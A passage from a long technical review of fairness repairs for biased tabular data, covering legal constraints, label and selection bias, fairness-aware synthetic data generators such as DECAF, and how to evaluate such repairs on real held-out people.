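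Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets providers of high-risk systems process special categories of personal data, such as ethnicity or health, to detect and correct bias. They may do so only where strictly necessary, and only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective. They must not pass these data to others, and must delete them once they have corrected the bias. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending this permission to other AI systems and to organisations that use them, while keeping the condition about synthetic data. Sex is not one of the special categories, so the condition would not apply to the lender's column for sex.

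The condition is hard to apply to these methods because a generator that balances ethnic groups has to learn from real records that include ethnicity. A provider may therefore need the sensitive data to produce the synthetic substitute.

US law restricts changes based on group membership, most explicitly for the decision rules that critics of repair prefer. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to adjust scores, use different cut-offs or otherwise alter the results of employment-related tests because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The text does not mention training data. An employer that edits past records could argue that it applies one model and one cut-off to everyone, but a court might see the edit as an indirect way of adjusting scores. Under *Ricci v. DeStefano*, an employer that takes race-based action to avoid liability for unequal effects needs a strong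 basis in evidence that it would otherwise be liable.

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination by sex or race in any aspect of a credit transaction. Its regulations also generally bar lenders from asking applicants about either, except in cases such as mortgages, so many lenders lack the data that a repair requires. An executive order of April 2025 also weakened the pressure to repair data by telling federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against practices that are neutral on their face but have unequal effects.

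### How a better model can look worse

Critics of repair often point out that it reduces accuracy. Researchers usually measure the reduction against the recorded labels, which is misleading if the labels are wrong. Suppose everyone the lender approved was creditworthy, and so were 100 of the 300 women it refused. The true rate of creditworthiness is then 50% for both sexes. The table compares three sets of decisions, assuming that the women who gain approval are among those wrongly refused.

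| Decisions | Agreement with recorded labels | Agreement with creditworthiness |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the recorded labels | 100% | 90% |
| Approve 60 more women and 60 fewer men | 88% | 90% |
| Approve 100 more women | 90% | 100% |

The best decisions appear to lower accuracy by ten percentage points. Keeping the overall approval rate constant, as Kamiran and Calders do, achieves parity but is no more accurate than doing nothing, because it refuses 60 creditworthy men. If the 100 extra approvals went instead to women who were not creditworthy, agreement with creditworthiness would fall to 80%. If the lender's refusals were all correct, the first column of figures would give the true accuracy, and both repairs would reduce it.

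### Denials injected into credit data

Real datasets rarely include the correct labels, so researchers test repairs by corrupting labels they assume are correct. van Breugel and colleagues did this with the credit dataset they also used to test DECAF's sensitivity to wrong graphs. They changed each approval in one ethnic group to a refusal with probability β. They then trained generators on the corrupted data and tested the resulting models against the original labels, repeating the process ten times for various values of β.

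The model trained on data that DECAF generated without any cuts ranked applicants less accurately as β rose. The next table gives results for one level of bias, but van Breugel and colleagues do not state which level. The AUC values are for the disadvantaged group.

| Training data | AUC on original labels | Demographic parity gap |
|---|---|---|
| DECAF, no cuts | 0.713 | 0.511 |
| DECAF, unawareness | 0.877 | 0.099 |
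| DECAF, demographic parity | 0.875 | 0.011 |
| ADS-GAN, ethnicity column deleted first | 0.827 | 0.413 |
| FairGAN | 0.680 | 0.510 |

The cuts for demographic parity lowered DECAF's AUC by about 0.11 on Adult but raised it by 0.16 on the credit data. This is partly because the two results were measured against different standards, but the cuts also did less damage on the credit data. They removed only one indirect path from the credit graph, whereas on Adult they removed the links between income and seven columns.

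The test also favours DECAF because the injected bias was a direct effect of ethnicity on approval, which is exactly what the method removes. Bias from a loan officer who penalised career breaks would be less obvious in the data. The dataset has only 379 records. Van Breugel and colleagues write that FairGAN reduced bias about as well as DECAF, but their table gives it one of the largest gaps.

They used the same data to compare DECAF's fixed and random substitutes for a person's ethnicity. Both removed the direct effect of ethnicity, but the random substitutes produced less realistic records for the disadvantaged group.

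### When parity corrects labels and when it overcorrects

Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019), in *Unlocking Fairness*, tested whether parity improves accuracy when accuracy is measured against correct labels. They treated the recorded outcomes in COMPAS as the truth, corrupted the labels used for training, and selected test data in which both groups had the same true rate. They also simulated data from scratch. Models that aimed at parity, including one trained with Kamiran and Calders' reweighting, sometimes scored worse than an ordinary model on the biased labels but scored better on the correct ones, and their lead grew with the amount of bias.

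The result changed when Wick and colleagues kept the real difference between the groups in COMPAS. Parity then reduced accuracy when the injected bias was small, and helped only when it was large enough. To see why, suppose 50% of men and 40% of women are creditworthy, and a repair raises women's recorded rate to 50%, which is 10 percentage points too high. This reduces the error if the biased labels put women at 25%, 15 points too low, but increases it if they put women at 35%, only 5 points too low.

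Missing records require a different correction. Suppose 600 women applied, the lender rightly approved 300 of them, and a fire then destroyed the files of 200 approved women. The surviving table has 100 approved and 300 refused women, the same figures as before, but every label is correct. A perfect model approves 25% of the women in this table. To reach the men's 50%, the model would also have to approve 100 women whom the lender rightly refused. It would then approve 400 of the original 600 women, or 67%.

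Wick and colleagues observed this kind of overcorrection. They fixed label bias at 20% and made positive examples from the protected group increasingly scarce in the training data. Reweighting and a parity penalty on the training data both produced models that favoured the protected group. A third method avoided the problem by applying its penalty to people without labels, drawn from the full population:

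loss = prediction error + η (p̄₁ − p̄₂)²

Here p̄₁ and p̄₂ are the two groups' average predicted probabilities, and η sets the strength of the penalty. The lender could use this method if it still had the features of all 1,200 original applicants, even without their outcomes.

### Which corrections recover the best rule

Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, showed when a correction recovers the most accurate decision rule. In their model, this rule gives positive decisions to the same share of each group and has the same error rate η in each. Bias affects only the disadvantaged group. It removes some of the group's records or changes some positive labels to negative, with a probability that does not depend on a person's features.

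An ordinary algorithm can fail badly on such data. Suppose the best rule would approve 300 women, of whom 200 are creditworthy, but two thirds of those 200 women's records disappear. About 67 creditworthy women and 100 others remain, so refusing them all produces fewer errors than approving them all.

| Correction | Missing records | Biased labels | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity constraint | Recovers the rule | Recovers the rule | Recovers the rule |
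| Equalised odds constraint | Recovers the rule | Fails | Fails |
| Reweighting | Recovers the rule | Recovers the rule | Fails |

Equal opportunity works because the remaining women with a positive label are still a random sample of all creditworthy women. The best rule therefore approves the same share of positively labelled women as it would have without the bias, so it satisfies the constraint. Equalised odds fails because the best rule also approves creditworthy women who were wrongly labelled negative. These approvals count as false positives and raise the women's false positive rate above the men's.

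Recovering the best rule with either constraint also requires that the rule be accurate enough and the advantaged group large enough. For a population that is 40% women, like the lender's applicants, Blum and Stangl's conditions for equal opportunity hold at any level of bias if η is below one sixth. Blum and Stangl also assume unlimited data. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends the result on equal opportunity to other distributions and types of model, provided that the best rule is itself fair and meets a condition called robustness.

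Reweighting increases the weight of women with positive labels until the women's positive rate matches the men's. If half of 200 creditworthy women have the wrong label, as in the lender's table, each of the 100 approved women gets a weight of 3. The method fails when two kinds of bias cancel out, so equal rates in a table do not prove that its labels are correct. Suppose 25% of men and 200 of 800 women are creditworthy. Half of the creditworthy women have the wrong label, and two thirds of the other 600 women are missing from the table. The table then holds 100 women with positive labels and 300 with negative ones, 100 of which are wrong. The women's positive rate is also 25%, so reweighting changes nothing.

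Blum and Stangl reject demographic parity in all three cases, but their counterexample applies only when records are missing. When only the labels are biased, every applicant is still in the table, so the best rule approves equal shares of both groups and satisfies parity. In their model, a parity constraint then recovers the best rule under the same condition as an equal opportunity constraint. This is consistent with Wick and colleagues' results.

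All these guarantees assume that bias affects members of a group at random, and they can fail when it doesn't. If the lender's staff mainly refused creditworthy women with career breaks, the approved women would not represent all creditworthy women. A model could then satisfy equal opportunity on the recorded labels and still refuse women with career breaks.

### The same repairs on biased and fair test data

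Legast, Calders and Fouss (2026), in *No evaluation without fair representation*, compared eight existing methods on student records with nearly equal results for men and women, which they took as the fair baseline. For label bias, they lowered the disadvantaged group's scores before converting them to pass or fail:

biased score = score − β × (half the range of scores) + random noise

For selection bias, they removed records in one of three ways: at random from the disadvantaged group, mostly from its low scorers, or from both its successful members and the other group's unsuccessful ones. They then tested each model on a biased and a fair version of the same test data.

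The table summarises results for an online science and technology course with 7,040 students. Men made up 82% of the students and were treated as the disadvantaged group. Reject-option classification changes uncertain predictions so that they are favourable for the disadvantaged group and unfavourable for the other group.

| Injected bias | Looked good on biased test data | Did well on fair test data |
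|---|---|---|
| Lower scores for men | Relabelling, deleting the sex column, adjusting predictions for equalised odds | Reject option aimed at parity or equal opportunity |
| Removal of successful men and unsuccessful women | Relabelling and reject option aimed at parity, judged by the parity gap | Reweighting, deleting the sex column, reject option aimed at error rates |

The methods that did best on the fair data seemed to perform poorly on the data with biased labels, in both accuracy and fairness. Relabelling is meant to correct labels, so its failure is surprising. It probably failed because it keeps the overall pass rate constant. If bias halved the men's rate from 48% to 24% and the women's stayed at 50%, the overall rate would be about 29%. Relabelling would bring both groups to that figure, far below the true rate of either.

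Relabelling and the parity version of the reject option created a bias against women when the injected bias was selective removal, because they closed a gap that existed only in the damaged data. Reweighting did well here, unlike in Wick and colleagues' test, but that test combined two kinds of bias, while Legast and colleagues injected one at a time.

Label bias distorts accuracy and equalised odds but not the parity gap, which does not use labels. Selection bias distorts all three, though it distorts equalised odds the least.

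Removing the disadvantaged group's records purely at random hardly affected models trained on the larger datasets. When selective removal did affect a model, training without the group could be fairer than training on a distorted sample of it, if enough other records remained. Real records from a small group may therefore be more useful for testing a model than for training it. This applies only where the same rule suits both groups, as in these datasets.

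### Bias from human decision makers

Human prejudice may not follow the formulas used to inject bias into data, so Lenders and Calders (2022), in *A New Benchmarking Dataset for Fair ML*, built a dataset in which people supplied the bias. Each record has a fair label, which reflects what the person deserved, and a second label from decision makers who were biased against men. *Real-life performance of fairness interventions* (2023) argues that such data capture more of the complexity and noise of real decisions than simulations do.

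The decision makers in the study predicted students' grades, and Lenders and Calders converted these predictions into binary labels. According to Legast and colleagues, some methods that did well on the biased labels did worse on the fair ones in the first tests on the dataset. *Targeted Approaches Against Discrimination* (Lenders, 2024) uses the dataset as an alternative to judging methods by a single fairness measure. This approach still depends on accepting one set of labels as fair. If teachers' marks already favoured one sex, a method that reproduced them perfectly would pass the test and keep that bias.

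### Telling biased labels from real differences

The experiments that favour parity start from groups with equal or nearly equal true rates. Wick and colleagues arranged this in their main tests, Blum and Stangl assumed it, and Legast and colleagues chose datasets in which it roughly held. These studies don't establish whether the lender's gap of 0.25 reflects wrong refusals. That question can be settled only with evidence from outside the table.

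- **A measure that doesn't depend on the suspected decision maker.** Blum and Stangl cite research on crimes for which arrest rates differ greatly between groups although the groups commit them at similar rates. This suggests that arrest labels are biased for those crimes.
- **Controlled changes to applications.** If loan officers receive otherwise identical files with a man's or a woman's name and refuse the women more often, they are discriminating directly. The experiment would not detect unfair rules that apply to everyone, such as a penalty for career breaks.
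- **Outcomes of borderline approvals.** If women who only just obtained a loan repay more often than men who only just did, the lender probably set a higher bar for women. Averages over all borrowers can mislead. Suppose the lender approves anyone with at least an 80% chance of repaying. If half the approved men have an 80% chance and half a 90% chance, while all approved women have a 90% chance, women repay more often on average despite facing the same bar.
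- **A complete list of applicants.** If the application log contains 600 women and the training table only 400, records are missing, and the lender should restore or reweight them before it changes any labels.

The most direct evidence would come from lending to a random sample of the applicants the lender would normally refuse. If a third of the women in the sample repaid but almost none of the men did, the lender would have good reason to think its labels were biased against women. It would also learn which of these women it had misjudged, which no parity target can reveal. The lender would lose money on some of these loans, and borrowers who defaulted could end up worse off than if it had refused them.

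## Does a balanced table lead to balanced decisions about real people?

Suppose outside evidence convinces the lender that its staff refused women unfairly, and it repairs its table until both sexes have an approval rate of 40%. The repair can help people only when a model trained on that table scores new applicants, whose incomes, debts and career breaks still differ by sex. The model can therefore approve men more often even though both sexes had equal approval rates in its training data.

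### How parity gets lost

Zhang, Wu and Wu (2017), in *Achieving Non-Discrimination in Prediction*, derived the exact relationship for a model applied to the people in its own training table:

gap in predictions = gap in labels + (FP_men − FN_men) − (FP_women − FN_women)

FP is the share of the whole group that the model approves despite a label of 0, and FN is the share it refuses despite a label of 1. After relabelling, the lender's table holds 240 approved men and 160 approved women. Suppose the model approves 60 men labelled 0 and refuses 30 men labelled 1, and approves 20 women labelled 0 and refuses 60 women labelled 1. It then approves 270 men (45%) and 120 women (30%), a gap of 0.15, although the table it learned from had no gap. Such errors are likely after relabelling, because the 60 promoted women may have nearly the same features as women who remain refused.

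The formula applies only when new people resemble those in the table. A repair that changes features breaks this condition, because new applicants' features haven't been repaired. Zhang, Wu and Wu tested both problems on a simulated population modelled on Adult, in which the gap between men and women was 0.13. They drew 100 training sets of 10,000 people and trained decision trees on them. Kamiran and Calders' relabelling cut the gap in the labels to 0.0002, but the trees' predictions still had a gap of 0.061. Flipping some predictions at random to even out the errors reduced it to 0.013. A feature repair like Feldman and colleagues' left a gap of 0.107 even after this step.

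That last result applies to someone who has the repaired table but cannot repair new applicants' features, a step that Feldman and colleagues' method requires. Zhang, Wu and Wu also report a label gap of only 0.001 for this repair, which is puzzling because changing features alone cannot alter approval rates.

Other experiments also found that models trained on balanced tables can still discriminate. In *An exploration of algorithmic discrimination in data and classification* (2018), the Adult data had the least discrimination of four repaired datasets, but models trained on it discriminated the most. In *FairGAN* (2018), models trained on tables from two simpler generators still discriminated against real people, while those trained on FairGAN's table had only a small gap.

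Someone who tests a model only on the published table can miss the problem, as in the earlier example of a shuffled sex column. *Synthetic Data* (2022) calls it an open problem whether an organisation could make one fair table for all its uses, because a model's fairness depends on the features of the people it scores.

### A sound test

The evidence has to come from real people whom neither the repair nor the model has seen:

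1. Set aside some of the real records before fitting anything, and leave them unrepaired.
2. Repair the remaining records, or fit a generator to them, and train a model on the result.
3. Score the people set aside. Compare the groups' rates of positive predictions and errors, and measure AUC.
4. Run the same procedure without the repair, keeping the split, the generator and the random seed (the number that starts a program's random choices) the same.
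5. Repeat both runs with other splits and seeds, and average the differences.

The pairing in step 4 matters because chance can change the gap as much as a repair does. Suppose a repair narrows the gap from 0.22 to 0.14 with one seed and from 0.31 to 0.24 with another. The second seed's repaired table looks worse than the first seed's unrepaired one, but the paired differences, 0.08 and 0.07, are similar.

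The measured gap also depends on how the data are split. If the lender set aside 180 men and 120 women, the gap would have a standard error of about 0.05. Panagiotou and colleagues found that results varied much more between splits than between repeated runs of a generator on the same split.

Researchers should also tune the unrepaired model as much as the repaired one. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026), which tested methods for images rather than tables, found that well-tuned ordinary training could match or beat methods designed for fairness.

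### Three cuts on ten generators

In *Portable Causal Fairness Across Synthetic Data Generator Families*, published in September 2026, Golob, Pentyala and De Cock ran a large test of this kind. They applied DECAF's three sets of edge cuts, for unawareness, conditional fairness and demographic parity, to ten generators from four families:

- Three marginals-based generators, including the MST generator that PreFair modifies. They reproduce noisy counts for selected pairs of columns.
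- Four causal GANs, including DECAF itself.
- Two causal diffusion models, one of them with a privacy guarantee.
- TabPFN, a network pretrained on tabular prediction. It takes the real records as context and needs no further training.

Six of the ten generators offer differential privacy, and Golob and colleagues ran these at three privacy levels. Two datasets, five seeds, three choices of protected and admissible attributes, and a version without cuts brought the total to 2,640 runs. They trained a model on each table and measured the parity gap on real held-out people, using the largest gap when there were several protected attributes. Each entry below gives the gap, then the AUC, with private generators shown at the middle privacy level.

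| Family and dataset | No cut | Unawareness | Conditional fairness | Demographic parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginals-based, Adult | 0.210 / 0.794 | 0.192 / 0.795 | 0.125 / 0.737 | 0.103 / 0.640 |
| Causal GAN, Adult | 0.164 / 0.770 | 0.144 / 0.762 | 0.036 / 0.612 | 0.018 / 0.535 |
| Causal diffusion, Adult | 0.159 / 0.805 | 0.159 / 0.805 | 0.039 / 0.622 | 0.025 / 0.493 |
| TabPFN, Adult | 0.200 / 0.846 | 0.200 / 0.842 | 0.081 / 0.655 | 0.056 / 0.489 |
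| Marginals-based, COMPAS | 0.234 / 0.662 | 0.192 / 0.666 | 0.178 / 0.644 | 0.168 / 0.626 |
| Causal GAN, COMPAS | 0.254 / 0.653 | 0.216 / 0.649 | 0.219 / 0.620 | 0.160 / 0.554 |
| Causal diffusion, COMPAS | 0.218 / 0.647 | 0.156 / 0.633 | 0.159 / 0.601 | 0.137 / 0.515 |
| TabPFN, COMPAS | 0.338 / 0.693 | 0.226 / 0.676 | 0.225 / 0.633 | 0.104 / 0.536 |

The cuts for conditional fairness and demographic parity lowered the average gap in every family on both datasets. Only one of these 16 reductions, for conditional fairness with causal GANs on COMPAS, was within the margin of error. The unawareness cut made no clear difference on Adult. Stronger privacy did not make the cuts less effective. After the conditional fairness cut, the average gap stayed between 0.09 and 0.13 at all three privacy levels.

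These results are much less impressive when AUC is considered. Causal diffusion on Adult reached near-parity under the demographic parity cut, but its AUC of 0.493 means the model ranked high and low earners no better than chance. Under the conditional fairness cut, its AUC was 0.622, compared with 0.863 for a model trained on real data. The marginals-based generators kept much more of their predictive value, but also more of the gap. Golob and colleagues suggest this is because these generators exclude forbidden pairs of columns before training, while a causal generator must handle substitute values in combinations absent from its training data. Per edge removed, the conditional fairness cut reduced the AUC of causal GANs and diffusion models about 2.5 times as much.

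A useless model can still have a sizable gap. On COMPAS, the demographic parity cut reduced causal diffusion's AUC to 0.515, close to chance, but left a gap of 0.137. A model trained on uninformative labels can still pick up accidental patterns in features such as prior convictions, which remain related to race.

Golob and colleagues tried to keep failed models out of the comparison. One private GAN produced tables with the same outcome for everyone in 168 of 360 runs, and a model trained on such a table shows no gap between groups because it treats everyone the same. They therefore included a run only if a model trained on the matching table without cuts had an AUC above 0.6. This check excludes generators that failed even without cuts, but it doesn't exclude tables that the cuts made useless.

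### Why fidelity scores missed the loss

The standard fidelity measure hardly registered the damage. Golob and colleagues used total variation distance, which for a pair of columns is

½ Σ |P_synthetic(u, v) − P_real(u, v)|

summed over all combinations of values u and v. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for no overlap. Averaged over all pairs of columns, it changed by 0.001 under conditional fairness and 0.003 under demographic parity, while AUC fell by about 0.08 and 0.16.

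The averaging explains much of this. In the lender's table, the four cells hold 30%, 30%, 10% and 30% of the records. If sex and approval were independent, the shares would be 24%, 36%, 16% and 24%, so removing the relationship completely gives a distance of 0.12 for that pair. A table with 15 columns has 105 pairs, so this would raise the average distance by only about 0.001. Fidelity gives every pair the same weight, but a model that predicts approval depends mainly on the few pairs that include approval.

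The survey *Synthetic Tabular Data* (2025) also distinguishes fidelity, which a general statistical distance can measure, from utility, which depends on the task. In an extreme case, Nagesh and colleagues' generator had the lowest average error in correlations between columns (0.034) of all the methods they compared, but also the lowest average AUC (0.708). TabSyn, a diffusion model without a fairness objective, had a slightly larger correlation error (0.041) but an AUC of 0.860.

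Similar problems arise outside fairness research. *What fidelity metrics miss* (2026) describes a pilot in which four researchers analysed synthetic school data and asked for 25 checks against the real records. On average, 36% of their findings held in the real data, and groups of students with similar fidelity scores had very different confirmation rates. *OmniSynth* (2026) adds that researchers still know little about how controlled damage to a table affects these scores.

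### How much of the improvement is lost information

If a cut narrows the gap and also makes the model worse, the gap might have narrowed only because the model got worse. Golob and colleagues tested this in a larger study of 11 datasets. They scrambled the labels in the synthetic table without cuts until the model lost as much AUC as it had under the cut, then compared the two reductions in the gap.

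Suppose a cut lowers the gap from 0.20 to 0.05 and AUC from 0.85 to 0.65. If scrambled labels with an AUC of 0.65 give a gap of 0.077, noise alone has closed 0.123 of the 0.15, or 82%. These are the actual shares:

| Generator | Conditional fairness | Demographic parity |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN | 82% | 98% |
| Causal diffusion | 75% | 96% |

By this measure, randomly damaging the labels could therefore achieve almost all of the demographic parity cut. The conditional fairness cut did somewhat better, with 18% to 25% of its effect beyond what random damage could achieve.

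Noise closes the gap for a simple reason. If a program replaces a share q of the labels with random draws from the whole table, a person's probability p of a positive label becomes

p′ = (1 − q)p + qr

where r is the overall positive rate. The difference between the groups' label rates shrinks by the factor 1 − q, whatever caused it. In Adult, r is about 0.25, so a person needs an original probability of 0.75 to stay above a cut-off of 0.5 when q is one half. When q is two thirds, nobody with a probability below 1 reaches the cut-off. A model that learned these probabilities would predict a low income for nearly everyone, with almost no parity gap.

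This also shows a weakness in the control. Scrambling pulls all scores towards the average but, with enough data, keeps people in the same order. The gap at a fixed cut-off can therefore shrink well before AUC falls. By the time AUC has fallen far enough, the noise may have removed most positive predictions. The comparison would be fairer if each model's cut-off were set so that all models select the same overall share of people.

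The noise control may also undervalue the conditional fairness cut, which is meant to preserve differences that run through admissible attributes rather than achieve parity. Noise weakens fair and unfair relationships alike. It would be more relevant to compare the gaps among people with the same admissible attributes. Golob and colleagues report that the cuts for conditional fairness and demographic parity reduced this kind of gap in every family, but their noise figures concern the parity gap. Those figures also cover only the two families that lost the most AUC on Adult. The marginals-based generators, which gave up 0.057 of AUC on that dataset for a reduction of 0.086 in the gap, might do better against noise.

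Golob and colleagues still conclude that the cuts work with any generator that builds columns from a graph, so publishers can choose a generator for its privacy or quality and keep the fairness mechanism. Their experiments support this. They also value that the cut is built into the published table, so later users cannot remove it. Their claim that TabPFN is the best overall for utility and fairness is weaker, because no single table offers both advantages. Its AUC of 0.846 on Adult comes from the table without cuts, while its gap of 0.056 comes from the table with the demographic parity cut, where AUC was 0.489. They acknowledge that the small gap comes with a model near chance.

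### Judging a reported improvement

Comparing repairs at similar accuracy can shrink an apparent fairness advantage. Under the demographic parity cut on Adult, the marginals-based generators have a gap of 0.103 at an AUC of 0.640. TabPFN's gap is about half that, but its AUC is 0.15 lower. TabPFN under conditional fairness is a closer match, with a gap of 0.081 at an AUC of 0.655. Its gap is still smaller than the generators', but by much less.

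AUC also falls faster as the correction gets stronger, which a single pair of figures doesn't show. Krchova and colleagues tested their correction at five strengths. With LightGBM on Adult, the first quarter of the correction narrowed the gap by 0.053 and lowered AUC by 0.003. The last quarter narrowed the gap by 0.036 and lowered AUC by 0.012, about six times as much AUC lost for the same narrowing. A lender therefore needs a plot of the whole trade-off to decide how much correction to apply.

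Every such plot needs a noise baseline. Fairea provides one that takes little computation, by replacing a random 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of an untreated model's predictions with the more common label. If the lender's model approves 50% of men and 25% of women, turning a random 40% of all predictions into refusals lowers those rates to about 30% and 15%, and the gap falls from 0.25 to 0.15. An effective bias mitigation method should lose less accuracy than this baseline for the same gap. *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) applied the test to 17 methods on five datasets, with seven types of model and 50 random splits. In 25% of cases, the methods made both fairness and performance worse.

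Error rates by group can reveal flaws in a model that scores well on parity. If the lender refused everyone, the gaps for demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalised odds would all be zero, but the model would be wrong about 50% of men and 25% of women, by the recorded labels. In practice, Chen and colleagues found that the method that ranked first for parity ranked 15th of 17 for differences in error rates. False positives and false negatives need separate figures, because two groups can have the same total error rate while one mostly receives wrong refusals and the other mostly wrong approvals.

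Plain accuracy is the least informative measure on these datasets. Predicting a low income for everyone in Adult is right about 76% of the time, and predicting the more common outcome for everyone in COMPAS is right about 53% of the time. When Golob and colleagues ran the benchmark from *Where to Intervene?*, almost every method scored within a percentage point of these figures, however it had changed the data. Accuracy within groups can mislead in the same way. Few women in Adult are high earners, so a model can score well on them by predicting a low income for all of them.

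### Do recent papers meet these standards?

Many evaluations don't measure fairness. Zhang, Hu and colleagues examined seven papers on generating tables, mostly with language models, and found fairness measures in only two. Papers that do propose fairness methods often compare them with an untreated model. *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* found this comparison in 254 of 308 experiments. Noise baselines have become common in some software engineering research. *Diversity Drives Fairness* (2024), for example, reports that its ensemble method beat the Fairea baseline in 87.7% of cases.

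*FairFinGAN* (Le Quy, Nguyen Tuan and colleagues, 2026), which presents a GAN for financial data, shows what can go wrong without these checks. It first trains the generator for realism, then penalises it if a neural network trained on real data makes unequal predictions for the synthetic people. It evaluates the tables with cross-validation, which trains a model on four fifths of the records and tests it on the rest.

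Their figures indicate that the test records were synthetic. A neural network trained on a table from TabFairGAN, one of the rival generators, had a parity gap of 0.0 and a balanced accuracy of 0.5, which means it gave everyone the same prediction. That prediction was right 71.9% of the time. On the real Adult data, predicting a low income for everyone would have been right about 75% of the time, so the network must have been tested on records with a different mix of incomes. The results therefore cannot show how models trained on these tables would treat real applicants.

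How fair FairFinGAN appears also depends on the model trained on its data. When Le Quy and colleagues trained a neural network on data from the version with a parity penalty, the gap between men and women was 0.004, but balanced accuracy was 0.507, barely better than a constant guess. A decision tree trained on the same kind of table had a balanced accuracy of 0.698 and a gap of 0.132. For race, FairFinGAN failed to balance even the table itself, turning a label gap of 0.104 in the original data into a gap of 0.653 in the opposite direction.

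| Paper | Real held-out people | Repeats | Whole trade-off | Noise baseline | Error rates by group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krchova and colleagues | Yes | 10 synthetic tables | Yes | No | No |
| Panagiotou and colleagues | Yes | 3 splits | Yes | No | No |
| Le Quy and colleagues | No | 5 folds | No | No | Yes |
| Nagesh and colleagues | Yes | 3 seeds | No | No | One combined ratio |
| Golob and colleagues | Yes | 5 seeds, paired | No | For two families | In summary only |

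For each seed, Nagesh and colleagues trained a logistic regression and a neural network, and reported the better result on each measure. The parity ratio and the AUC for a dataset can therefore come from different models, so a user who trained either one might not get both figures.

Krchova and colleagues' results are the least likely to be a product of noise. Their full correction nearly removed the gap on Adult with a small loss of AUC, and it raised women's rates of positive predictions towards men's, whereas noise would have moved both sexes' rates towards the average. They considered only sex and averaged the gap over many cut-offs, so their figures are not directly comparable with Golob and colleagues'. Because they did not report true and false positive rates for women, their results show that more women would receive a positive prediction, but not how many of those women were high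 earners.

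## Do invented records beat reweighting, threshold changes or more real data?

A repair that narrows the gap among real people may still be needlessly complicated. Instead of generating records of approved women, the lender could give more weight to the 100 it already has, lower a cut-off or collect more real records.

### What a perfect generator adds

Full balancing adds 200 synthetic records to the lender's 100 approved women. If the generator is perfect, the synthetic women have the same mix of incomes, debts and careers as real approved women. On average, they then affect training exactly as if each of the 100 real women had a weight of 3:

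average loss = [loss on 600 men + loss on 300 refused women + 3 × loss on 100 approved women] / 1,200

Ma and colleagues base their fairness theory on this equivalence. They treat perfect augmentation as a reweighting of the cells and attribute any further difference to an imperfect generator.

A generator can still improve on weights in two ways. It can fill the space between real records, as SMOTE does, which helps decision trees in particular. It can also use information from outside the cell, such as a link between debts and income that holds for both men and women. According to *Synthetic Augmentation in Imbalanced Learning* (Ma and Zhang, 2026), the error of a generator that learns from n records shrinks at best in proportion to 1/√n. Ignoring constants, that is 0.10 for the 100 approved women and 0.03 for all 1,000 applicants. Learning from all applicants could therefore remove roughly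 two thirds of the error, but only if the groups share the same patterns.

### When a different cut-off gives the same decisions

Ma, Lyu and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Synthetic Data Augmentation Improve Score-Based Imbalanced Classification?*, compared augmentation with choosing a better cut-off, for two outcomes and without dividing people into groups. Adding perfect synthetic approvals raises every applicant's log-odds by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. A model flexible enough to represent the true probabilities already approaches the best possible ranking as real data accumulate. Augmentation may make its estimates more stable in a small sample, but it cannot raise the AUC that the model approaches, and generator errors can lower it.

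The same reasoning applies to groups if the model uses the sex column. Tripling the number of approved women multiplies every woman's odds of approval by 3 and leaves men's odds unchanged, so a woman's probability of 0.25 becomes 0.5. The lender could make the same decisions by keeping its original model and lowering the cut-off for women from 0.5 to 0.25. If the model does not use sex, augmentation changes the odds by different amounts for applicants with different features, so no single cut-off has the same effect, but reweighting still does.

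Changing cut-offs is also not enough when the model is too simple. Suppose the lender's model can use only one feature. Using income, it correctly approves 240 of the 300 approved men and 40 of the 100 approved women. Using career length, it correctly approves 180 of the men and 80 of the women. Both versions wrongly approve the same number of refused applicants. On the original data, income is the better feature, with 280 correct approvals against 260. If each approved woman counts three times, career length is better, by 420 to 360. Switching to career length raises women's true positive rate from 0.4 to 0.8 and lowers men's from 0.8 to 0.6. No cut-off could produce this change in the income model, because that model does not use career length.

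Ma, Lyu and Zhang proved that augmentation can improve the ranking in such cases, though the improvement shrinks as the generator's error grows. This gives augmentation an advantage over changing cut-offs, but not over reweighting. Giving each approved woman a weight of 3 also makes the model switch to career length, and it introduces no generator error.

### How many records to add

Ma and Zhang also studied how many synthetic records of a rare outcome to add when both outcomes should count equally. They split the loss on the augmented table into three parts:

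loss on augmented table = balanced loss + (π₀ − 1/2)φ + π̃ψ

Here π₀ is the share of records with the common outcome, and φ is the difference in loss between the common and rare outcomes. The share of synthetic records is π̃, and ψ is the difference in loss between synthetic and real records of the rare outcome. Full balancing sets π₀ to 1/2, which removes the second part but leaves the third part. Reweighting also removes the second part and does not add the third, but its estimates depend heavily on a few real records.

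Augmentation helps only if the imbalance pulls the model away from the best balanced rule. It may not, for example when the two outcomes mirror each other across the boundary. In that case, φ has no slope at the best rule, and synthetic records add only the generator's errors. Ma and Zhang proved that adding about as many synthetic records as there are records with the common outcome then makes the model converge more slowly than adding few or none.

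Even where the imbalance matters, equal numbers of common and rare records may be the wrong target. In one of Ma and Zhang's examples, a feature averages 0 for the common outcome and 1 for the rare one, but the generator's records for the rare outcome average 0.5. These records shift the model too little, so full balancing leaves an error however much real data the analyst collects. Adding four times as many synthetic records removes the error, and simulations with 20 common records for each rare one confirmed this. But if the generator's records are wrong in an unrelated direction, adding more of them can't correct the model.

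An analyst rarely knows which case applies, so Ma and Zhang recommend trying several multiples of the balancing amount and keeping the one with the lowest balanced loss on validation data. They tested this with SMOTE on 50 to 800 rare records and 20 times as many common ones. Over 100 runs, the tuned amount gave lower loss and fewer errors than full balancing, though the advantage shrank with more rare records. ACASA extends this tuning to the four combinations of group and outcome. In the simulations described earlier, its tuned weights left a smaller gap than full balancing with SMOTE.

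### Five generators and four ways to balance

Tests on real tables also count against full balancing. Panagiotou, Roy and Ntoutsi (2024), in *Synthetic Tabular Data Generation for Class Imbalance and Fairness*, compared five generators on Adult, German Credit, the Dutch census and a dataset of credit card clients. The generators were:

- a Gaussian copula, which models each column's distribution and the correlations between columns
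- CTGAN, a generative adversarial network for tables
- TVAE, a neural network that learns to compress and reconstruct records
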